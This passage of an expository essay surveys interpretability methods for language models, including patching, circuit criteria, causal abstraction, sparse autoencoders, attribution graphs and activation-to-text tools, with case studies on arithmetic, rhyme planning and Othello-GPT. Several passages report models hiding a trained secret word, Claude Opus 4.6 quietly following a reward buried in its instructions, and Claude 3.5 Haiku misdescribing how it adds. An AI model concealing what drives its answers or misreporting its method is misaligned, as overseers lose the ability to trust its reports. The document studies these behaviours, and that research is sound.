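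*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) uses patching to study subject-verb agreement in a real language model. Patching at the subject noun in the early layers changes the verb to match the new noun. Later in the network, one attention head writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction, and one neuron that appears to respond to this signal promotes verb forms such as "are" and "were". *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares such maps across languages to see whether a model uses similarly placed heads for agreement in each.

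Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, whereas the original direction tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose that two heads carry the subject's number and that either is sufficient. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run corrects the verb, so this test detects both heads. Corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing, because the other still works, so this test detects neither. If both heads are necessary, the results reverse.

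The results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Some swap the key words for others, while some add random noise to the vectors that represent those words. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. They recommend swapping words, partly because noise may push the network into states that never arise on ordinary text.

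A patching result applies only to the kind of prompt used in the experiment. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### Judging a circuit

A behaviour usually depends on many components. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads that largely accounts for how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes a head's output only along direct routes to a chosen later component, to find which heads feed into which. Broadly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last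 group copies the remaining name to the output.

They proposed three criteria for judging the result. $F(M)$ is the whole model's average score on the task, and $F(C)$ is its score when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated. $M\setminus K$ and $C\setminus K$ are the model and the circuit after researchers also ablate a set $K$ of the circuit's components.

Faithfulness means that the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, so that

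$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, damaging the circuit should have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model is present, so

$$|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of the other components for which

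$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))|$$

is large.

Redundant heads show why all three criteria are useful. Suppose that either head A or head B is enough to do the same job. A circuit that includes only A is faithful but incomplete, because ablating A breaks the circuit while the whole model still works using B. A circuit that includes both heads can still be minimal. Removing B makes no difference while A is working but a large difference once A is ablated, so B passes the minimality test with $K=\{A\}$.

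Researchers can't test every subset of a large circuit, since 26 attention heads have about 67 million subsets. They test a selection and search for the subsets most likely to expose a gap. The circuit for choosing names did much better on these tests than a simpler faithful circuit, but it failed the most demanding ones.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

Causal abstraction, which Geiger, Potts and Icard applied to neural networks in 2021, lets researchers test whether a model follows a given procedure, such as carrying digits when it adds. Researchers write down an algorithm and match each of its variables to an internal state of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a state always has the same effect on the network's output as changing the matching variable has on the algorithm's output.

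The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which researchers use the algorithm to predict the result. For example, in column addition, 23 + 34 has no carry and 27 + 35 has a carry of 1. Using the carry from 27 + 35 when adding 23 + 34 leaves the units digit at 7 but makes the tens digit 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which gives 67.

Researchers then do the same thing to the network. While the model processes 27 + 35, they save the state that supposedly holds the carry. They insert that state while the model processes 23 + 34. If the model outputs 67, the state has behaved like a carry. The result is convincing because 67 is not the answer to either sum. The model would output 62 if the state held the whole answer, and 57 if the state had no effect.

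Interchange accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. Let $D$ be a set of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{v\leftarrow s}(b)=A_{v\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where $M_{v\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the model's output on $b$ after the state matched to variable $v$ has been copied from $s$, and $A_{v\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

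The choice of pairs can inflate this figure. Among random two-digit sums, 45% need a carry from the units, so in about half of random pairs, either both sums need a carry or neither does. The algorithm predicts no change for those pairs. A model that always adds correctly would therefore score about 50% even if the state the researchers picked had no effect on its answers. Pairs in which only one sum needs a carry give a fairer test.

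*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses "interchange accuracy" more loosely, to mean the fraction of the model's predictions that a patch flips. Its preferred measure is the change in the logit difference, which can show a partial effect even when the model's answer stays the same.

### Finding features without choosing them in advance

To use interchange interventions, researchers need an algorithm in mind and an idea of where the network might represent its variables. Individual neurons are often poor candidates because many respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap.

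Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate them. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation $h$ and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, each with a strength $f_i$ that is zero or positive:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts the dictionary, the constant $b$ and the rule that calculates the strengths from $h$. In a common version, it minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

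The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Suppose that using one more feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 1. With $\lambda=0.3$, the feature adds 0.6 to the second term, so using it lowers the total loss, but with $\lambda=0.6$ it adds 1.2 and raises the total.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in this objective rewards features that people can understand. Many features are understandable anyway, but researchers have to label them afterwards. A person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, writes a label, and tests whether the label predicts when the feature will be active on other texts. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only tends to occur alongside what the feature responds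 to. To learn what the feature does, researchers strengthen or suppress it and observe the model's output.

### Linking features into a traced computation

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, without showing how earlier features produce later ones. Transcoders help with this. Instead of rebuilding an activation, a transcoder imitates an MLP, one of the components that transform the vector at each position. It takes the vector $h$ that enters the MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few features at a time. Leaving out the constant, its objective is

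$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h)-\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(h)$$

A transcoder can replace an MLP because it approximates the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers. Researchers replace all the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder to obtain a replacement model, which approximates the original but has components that they can label.

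An attribution graph traces what the replacement model does on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. An arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$a_{s\to t}=f_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $f_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target, given the attention patterns on that prompt. A feature with activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. Researchers discard the weakest links, group similar features, and read the remaining graph as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer.

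Šekrst and Geld explain how researchers test such a hypothesis, using an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers asked the company's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

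The experiment used features from the transcoder, but the original model produced the answer, so the intervention would probably have failed if the transcoder had misrepresented the computation. This makes the check partly independent of the replacement model, although researchers can test only the features that the transcoder provides. The check is also laborious, because someone must interpret a separate graph for each prompt.

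### Translating activations into text

To make activations easier to read, researchers have begun to train language models to describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's internal state at those tokens. They trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about whether a film review was positive, what instructions a chatbot had received, and which words came just before or after the activations.

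The researchers then tested the oracles on models with known secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word but had been trained never to say it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the prompt, so the oracle could not have found it just by reconstructing the prompt.

In many other tests, an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, a risk that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns about. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the input text alone was enough to match the performance of one leading method. To rule this out, researchers can keep the text fixed and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in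 which three fine-tuned models with different secret words processed the same text, and their activations produced three different readings.

Natural language autoencoders do not need a question or a set of known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two adapted copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation, $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error

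$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A value of 0.7 means that the error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached values between 0.6 and 0.8.

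A false description can still produce a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this. Before the main training, both copies normally learn from plausible descriptions written by Claude, but the experimenters had Claude write false ones instead. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. This was a small model with limited training data, but even Anthropic's autoencoder for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 often gets details wrong. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, and its claims about specific details 24% of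 the time.

Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other means, such as editing the verbaliser's description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the relevant activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

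This is good evidence that something in the activation related to the description influences the choice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further and interpret it as the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

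A stricter test of the descriptions is whether they help predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd behaviours and tested which prompt changes affected them. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model then predicted the effects of such changes from a transcript. Access to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the altered part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. The researchers excluded tools that intervene on the model, so the result is not evidence against patching.

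Text descriptions are better at revealing information that a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. This suggests that behavioural tests had underestimated what the model could infer from the essays, although the model that writes the descriptions is itself trained and may have contributed something. With longer training, some scores fell while the reconstructions continued to improve, as one would expect if the training objective rewards something other than useful descriptions. A short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

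The table matches each method to the kind of claim it can support.

| Method | What it shows | Capability claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information can be read from an activation | How the model works, but only weakly |
| Ablation | The model needs a component on the tested prompts | How the model works |
| Activation patching | A component carries the difference between two prompts | How the model works |
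| Circuit tests | A set of components accounts for the behaviour on the tested prompts | How the model works |
| Interchange intervention | Internal states play the roles of an algorithm's variables | How the model works, and success on new inputs if the match holds there |
| Sparse autoencoder | Candidate features, which need causal tests | How the model works, as a hypothesis |
| Attribution graph | A candidate route from input to output on one prompt | How the model works on that prompt, if interventions confirm it |
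| Activation-to-text methods | Information that an activation may contain | That a hidden capability is present, as a hypothesis |

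## What tracing has revealed about particular capabilities

Researchers usually trace a capability that a model has already shown in its outputs. Their most complete result is for a tiny transformer that only does modular addition, in which whole-number sums wrap around at a fixed number.

### Modular addition

In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

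The test covered every pair left out of training, so it settled whether the network could do the task. It also ruled out a stored table of answers, because the network had never seen the answers to those pairs, and tracing was needed only to find the method the network used.

The network turns out to place each number on circles. On circle $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the angles of the two numbers, $\alpha=w_k a$ and $\beta=w_k b$, using a formula from school trigonometry:

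$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The network needs no separate step for the modulus, because turning through 126 steps ends at the same point as turning through 13. Finally, it gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of the terms

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

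One circle would not be enough. With $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. Circles with larger $k$ separate neighbours better, but they also give high scores to some distant wrong answers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2.

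The researchers inferred this method from the weights. They first applied a Fourier transform to the table that turns each number into a vector, splitting it into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. The researchers then examined the weights that turn 512 neurons into scores for 113 answers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced these weights with an error of less than 0.55%. Along each direction, the neurons' output was close to a multiple of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, which explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

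Ablation confirmed the account. Removing the ten directions raised the network's loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only those directions halved the original loss.

Tracing also showed that the trigonometric method was forming before test scores improved. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, the network still did badly on unseen pairs, but when the researchers removed everything except the five frequencies from its output, the loss on what remained was falling. Accuracy jumped later, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. A tester would have reported that the capability was absent when much of the mechanism was already in place. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for only because they had analysed the finished network, and they had no general way to predict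 when accuracy would jump.

The result does not show how every network adds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had found that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in an image generator that receives and produces numbers as pictures.

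Researchers can also misread a mechanism. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found every frequency in use, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of Fourier transform. Multiplying modulo a prime is equivalent to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the transform was applied over these exponents, the network showed a few clean frequencies. Testing the network's answers could not have exposed the mistake, because both accounts predict the same answers.

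### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add while learning many other things, and the methods researchers have found in them are less tidy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) first examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows the attribution graph for 36 + 59, which contains two parallel paths.

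On the approximate path, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model has to predict the publication year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model uses the same step well beyond written sums, including in citations, where few testers would have thought to look for addition.

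When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as before. Tracing therefore contradicts the model's account of its method, but not the behavioural claim that it can add. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

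The two methods should also fail differently. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, a mistake that is possible only in sums with a carry. If the model's approximate path were wrong by more than five, the answer could be ten too high or ten too low, even in sums without a carry. A tester who knew about the two paths could look for those errors.

Two studies of other models seem to disagree about how general such methods are. Nikankin and colleagues identified the neurons that matter for arithmetic, described what each responds to, and concluded that the models use a large collection of simple rules, or a "bag of heuristics". Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, add that in Meta's Llama 3 these rules apply only to restricted ranges of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded instead that language models add using trigonometry. In their account,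 models represent each number on several circles at once, and a further direction for the number's size stretches a circle into a helix.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 looks like a simple rule on its own, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle with ten places. The remaining disagreement is about the range of inputs each mechanism can handle. A set of narrow rules should leave gaps where accuracy drops, whereas a single trigonometric procedure should work about equally well wherever the model represents numbers accurately. A model could also use both. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found evidence of heuristics in a related task, but notes that its methods cannot rule out exact computation alongside them.

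*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a general mechanism for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than adding on the circle of twelve it uses to represent months. It uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer's MLP, for all the addition tasks in the study. The neurons form groups that each work on a circle of a different size. For example, 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on a circle of five but have different positions on a circle of 20.

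Damage to those neurons should therefore impair both ordinary sums and questions about months, while a fault in the final conversion should affect only the questions about months. A model could also have a general way of adding numbers and still fail on unfamiliar symbols because it cannot convert them into numbers. The finding therefore complicates the older argument in *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which cites evidence that models good at ordinary sums do badly on problems with unfamiliar symbols, and treats this as a sign that they rely on surface patterns.

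### Two-step recall

Anyone can check that Claude 3.5 Haiku gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer alone doesn't show that the model identified the state first, because it might have memorised a similar sentence. The main evidence for an intermediate step is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's Texas features with California features from a matching question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

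They also suppressed groups of features one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. We would expect these results if the model used a two-step procedure, in which the state and the request for a capital can change separately.

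However, the graph contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well. Tracing therefore confirmed that the model combines the two facts on this prompt, but showed that it does not rely only on combining them. For a famous city, both paths lead to the right answer. A direct association is less likely to help with an obscure town that seldom appears in the same text as its state capital, so such towns would better test whether the model can combine facts.

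The researchers found a similar intermediate step in a medical example. They told the model about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on her right side, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this answer passed through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think this finding can justify trusting the model only on similar diagnoses, because the connections are specific to this disease and its symptoms.

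### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger like that of "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that rhymed.

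Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made the model end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. Interventions at other positions had no effect on the ending. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word spoiled the rhyme, for example by following a line ending in "light" with one ending in "green".

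These results show that the model sometimes plans, but not that it always does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may have written the others without planning, or the transcoder may have missed the relevant features. The 70% figure doesn't resolve this, because it measures how often an inserted plan succeeds, not how often the model makes one.

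### Board states and street maps

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or the state of the board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the list of moves does not directly give the colour of each disc.

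The model nearly always chose legal moves, even in games that began with C5, which make up about a quarter of the game tree and which the researchers had withheld from training. This showed that the model wasn't just recalling memorised games, but it might still have used rules of thumb that never involved the whole board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, describes how researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the model.

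Linear probes at first failed to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, but such probes can compute part of the answer themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nanda and colleagues then labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, since the rules depend on whose discs they are, regardless of colour. With these labels, linear probes read every square almost perfectly.

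To test whether the model used this information, both teams edited its internal representation of the board, for example by changing a disc's colour. The model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one, which confirmed that it relies on this representation. Later researchers found similar representations in larger, newer models trained on the game.

But the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough at that stage. Lin and colleagues found some candidates for these rules, including neurons that track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late in the game. Unusual endgames are therefore a good place to look for illegal moves.

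A similar experiment with Manhattan taxi routes produced behavioural evidence for the opposite conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict a taxi's next turn. Its turns were nearly always legal, but some of its routes implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when the researchers forced frequent detours. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the city's street map.

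Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later traced these failures and recovered an accurate map from the model's activations. The model failed because, on unusually long routes and detours, it recorded the taxi's position on that map too weakly, so noise could make it act as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection. Although the model still cannot reliably handle detours, the finding refutes the explanation that it lacks a map and suggests that a repair should start with how it tracks the taxi's position.

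Tracing can also show that a model's success depends on a pattern that can fail on other inputs. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it did so reliably. They found attention heads that used the names of actors, which correlated with the verdicts in the data. Swapping in an actor associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the classification. A tester could have swapped the names without looking inside the model, but would first have needed to suspect that they mattered.

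Behavioural tests can sometimes show how far a capability extends without evidence from tracing. Millière and Buckner describe models that were trained only on text in which subjects and verbs are adjacent, yet still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. But that experiment requires control over the training data, which evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

### Three tiers of understanding

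Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can have three tiers of understanding. They think understanding consists of grasping connections, and each tier involves a different kind of connection.

The first tier, conceptual understanding, requires a feature that unifies different appearances of the same thing. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. The feature also affected the model's behavior. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

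The last test matters because a feature can correlate with the bridge without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that an internal state represents something if it meets four conditions: it carries information about that thing, the system can use the information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing factory, but a traveller uses only what it shows about the streets. A successful probe establishes only the first condition, while the edited Othello boards come much closer to satisfying all four.

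The second tier, understanding the state of the world, means connecting features into facts. Some of these facts are fixed during training, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. Beckmann and Queloz cite interventions that trace the recall of such facts mainly to MLP layers. Other facts change while the model is running, and for these their chief evidence is Othello-GPT's internal representation of the game board.

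At the third tier, principled understanding, a model has a compact procedure that produces the right answers for a whole class of problems. Their clearest example is the modular addition network, which replaced memorised answers with a method that worked on new pairs of numbers. They exclude induction heads, which work for any content but in their view do not embody a principle that connects facts. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence, such as writing "Jordan" after "Michael" when the full name has appeared earlier. They also distinguish using a principle learned in training from discovering a new one while answering a question.

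The tiers help us judge how far a success should extend to untested cases. A general addition circuit supports expectations about sums that nobody has tested, whereas a feature for preeclampsia tells us only what to expect for that disease. But the clearest evidence for the highest tier comes from a network trained on a single task, and large models combine such circuits with many other mechanisms.

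### When mechanisms are mixed

Beckmann and Queloz base an objection to their own framework on this mixture. If a model's answers come from both sound procedures and shortcuts, it is unclear whether to say that the model understands. Even a sound procedure may not determine the answer. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly distinguishes valid syllogisms from invalid ones, but other mechanisms that respond to a syllogism's content can override the circuit. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if its premises are absurd.

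Work by Merullo and colleagues suggests that such mixtures are widespread. They removed weights that could be altered with little effect on a model's average loss across many inputs. This suppressed verbatim recitation and the recall of facts without a source text, but largely preserved logical reasoning. A single score combining these abilities would not show this difference.

Beckmann and Queloz reply that people use shortcuts too, so shortcuts alone cannot rule out understanding. They concede that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases, whereas language models seem to lack central control over their competing mechanisms. They conclude in the 2025 paper that models can have real understanding but do not deserve the same trust as a mind that relies on fewer, more unified principles.

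Their 2026 paper gives a fuller reply. It argues that a model can be using a sound method on a problem even if the circuit that researchers previously identified is inactive, because another circuit may implement such a method. It also argues that a model that relies on a crude heuristic doesn't necessarily lack understanding. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate that 36 + 59 is near 92 would be useless alone, but together with the last digit it gives the exact answer.

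Queloz and Beckmann judge case by case whether a model understands what it is doing. On their definition, it does when its output comes from sound circuitry that the input has activated correctly and that controls the result. This circuitry may combine several mechanisms and need not be the same every time. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its hold, which depends on how reliably the circuitry governs the output. A model with a deep but weakly held understanding could score the same as one with a shallow but firmly held understanding.

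This account answers the claim that a mixture of reliable and unreliable mechanisms makes any verdict on a capability impossible, but it makes verdicts hard to reach. On this account, circuitry is sound partly because it would succeed reliably if it were active and in control. Showing this requires evidence about outputs, as does Harding and Sharadin's similar test of what a model would do if it "tried". Rai and colleagues supplied such evidence for a bracket-balancing task. They raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100% by amplifying the more reliable mechanisms in models that were failing. For most capabilities, nobody has identified the reliable mechanisms well enough to try this.

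## Whether a traced mechanism is the correct and complete explanation

Researchers accept an account of a mechanism, such as the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because it passes certain tests. Passing is good evidence only if wrong accounts would usually fail. To check this, several groups ran the tests on networks small enough to examine exhaustively, or on networks that had learned nothing, and found that wrong or meaningless accounts often passed.

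### Rival explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Different methods can compute XOR through different intermediate steps and always give the same outputs. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. When both inputs are 1, both checks succeed in the first method and both fail in the second.

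The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could try every possible circuit. The researchers deleted everything outside a candidate circuit and kept the candidate if it still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 such circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign every neuron a logical operation that matched its activations, and found an average of 536 assignments.

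They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. They tried two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could compute. Both matched the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, which means that every swap of activations changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches across the two formulas.

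As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of rival circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

A wrong explanation has fewer chances to fail on XOR, which has only four possible inputs, than on a language model's behaviour, where it has to fit a great many prompts. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to about four. This suggests that a network trained to do more has fewer possible explanations. The test for circuits was also lenient. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which requires damage to have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model, might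 have eliminated many of the 85 circuits. Still, anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models needs to show why.

How much this matters depends on the claim. All 85 circuits compute XOR, so finding many of them doesn't cast doubt on the network's ability to compute it. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict or control the network. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

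That comparison is less reassuring for a model that adds, because two explanations can agree on every sum researchers have traced but disagree about others. For example, they might differ on whether a carry from the units can reach the hundreds. Both could fit the evidence until somebody traces a sum like 56 + 44. A claim that the model will succeed on untested inputs is therefore only as secure as the reasons for preferring one explanation to its rivals.

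### When the map does the computing

To run an interchange intervention, researchers must decide where in the network to look for a variable such as the carry. It may be spread over many neurons, so they often train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_b),\,\phi(h_s))\big)$$

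Here $h_b$ is the activation from the base input, $h_s$ is the activation from the source input, and $h'$ is the activation that researchers insert. They usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, in effect rotations, which assumes that the network represents each variable along certain directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction is close to meaningless without a limit on how complicated the map between network and algorithm can be. Under some further assumptions, there is a map that gives perfect interchange accuracy between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task whose steps can fit into the network's layers. The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce the same activation. Each activation then identifies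 its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can work out what the algorithm would answer and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. In that case the map is computing the algorithm, and the network might work in an entirely different way.

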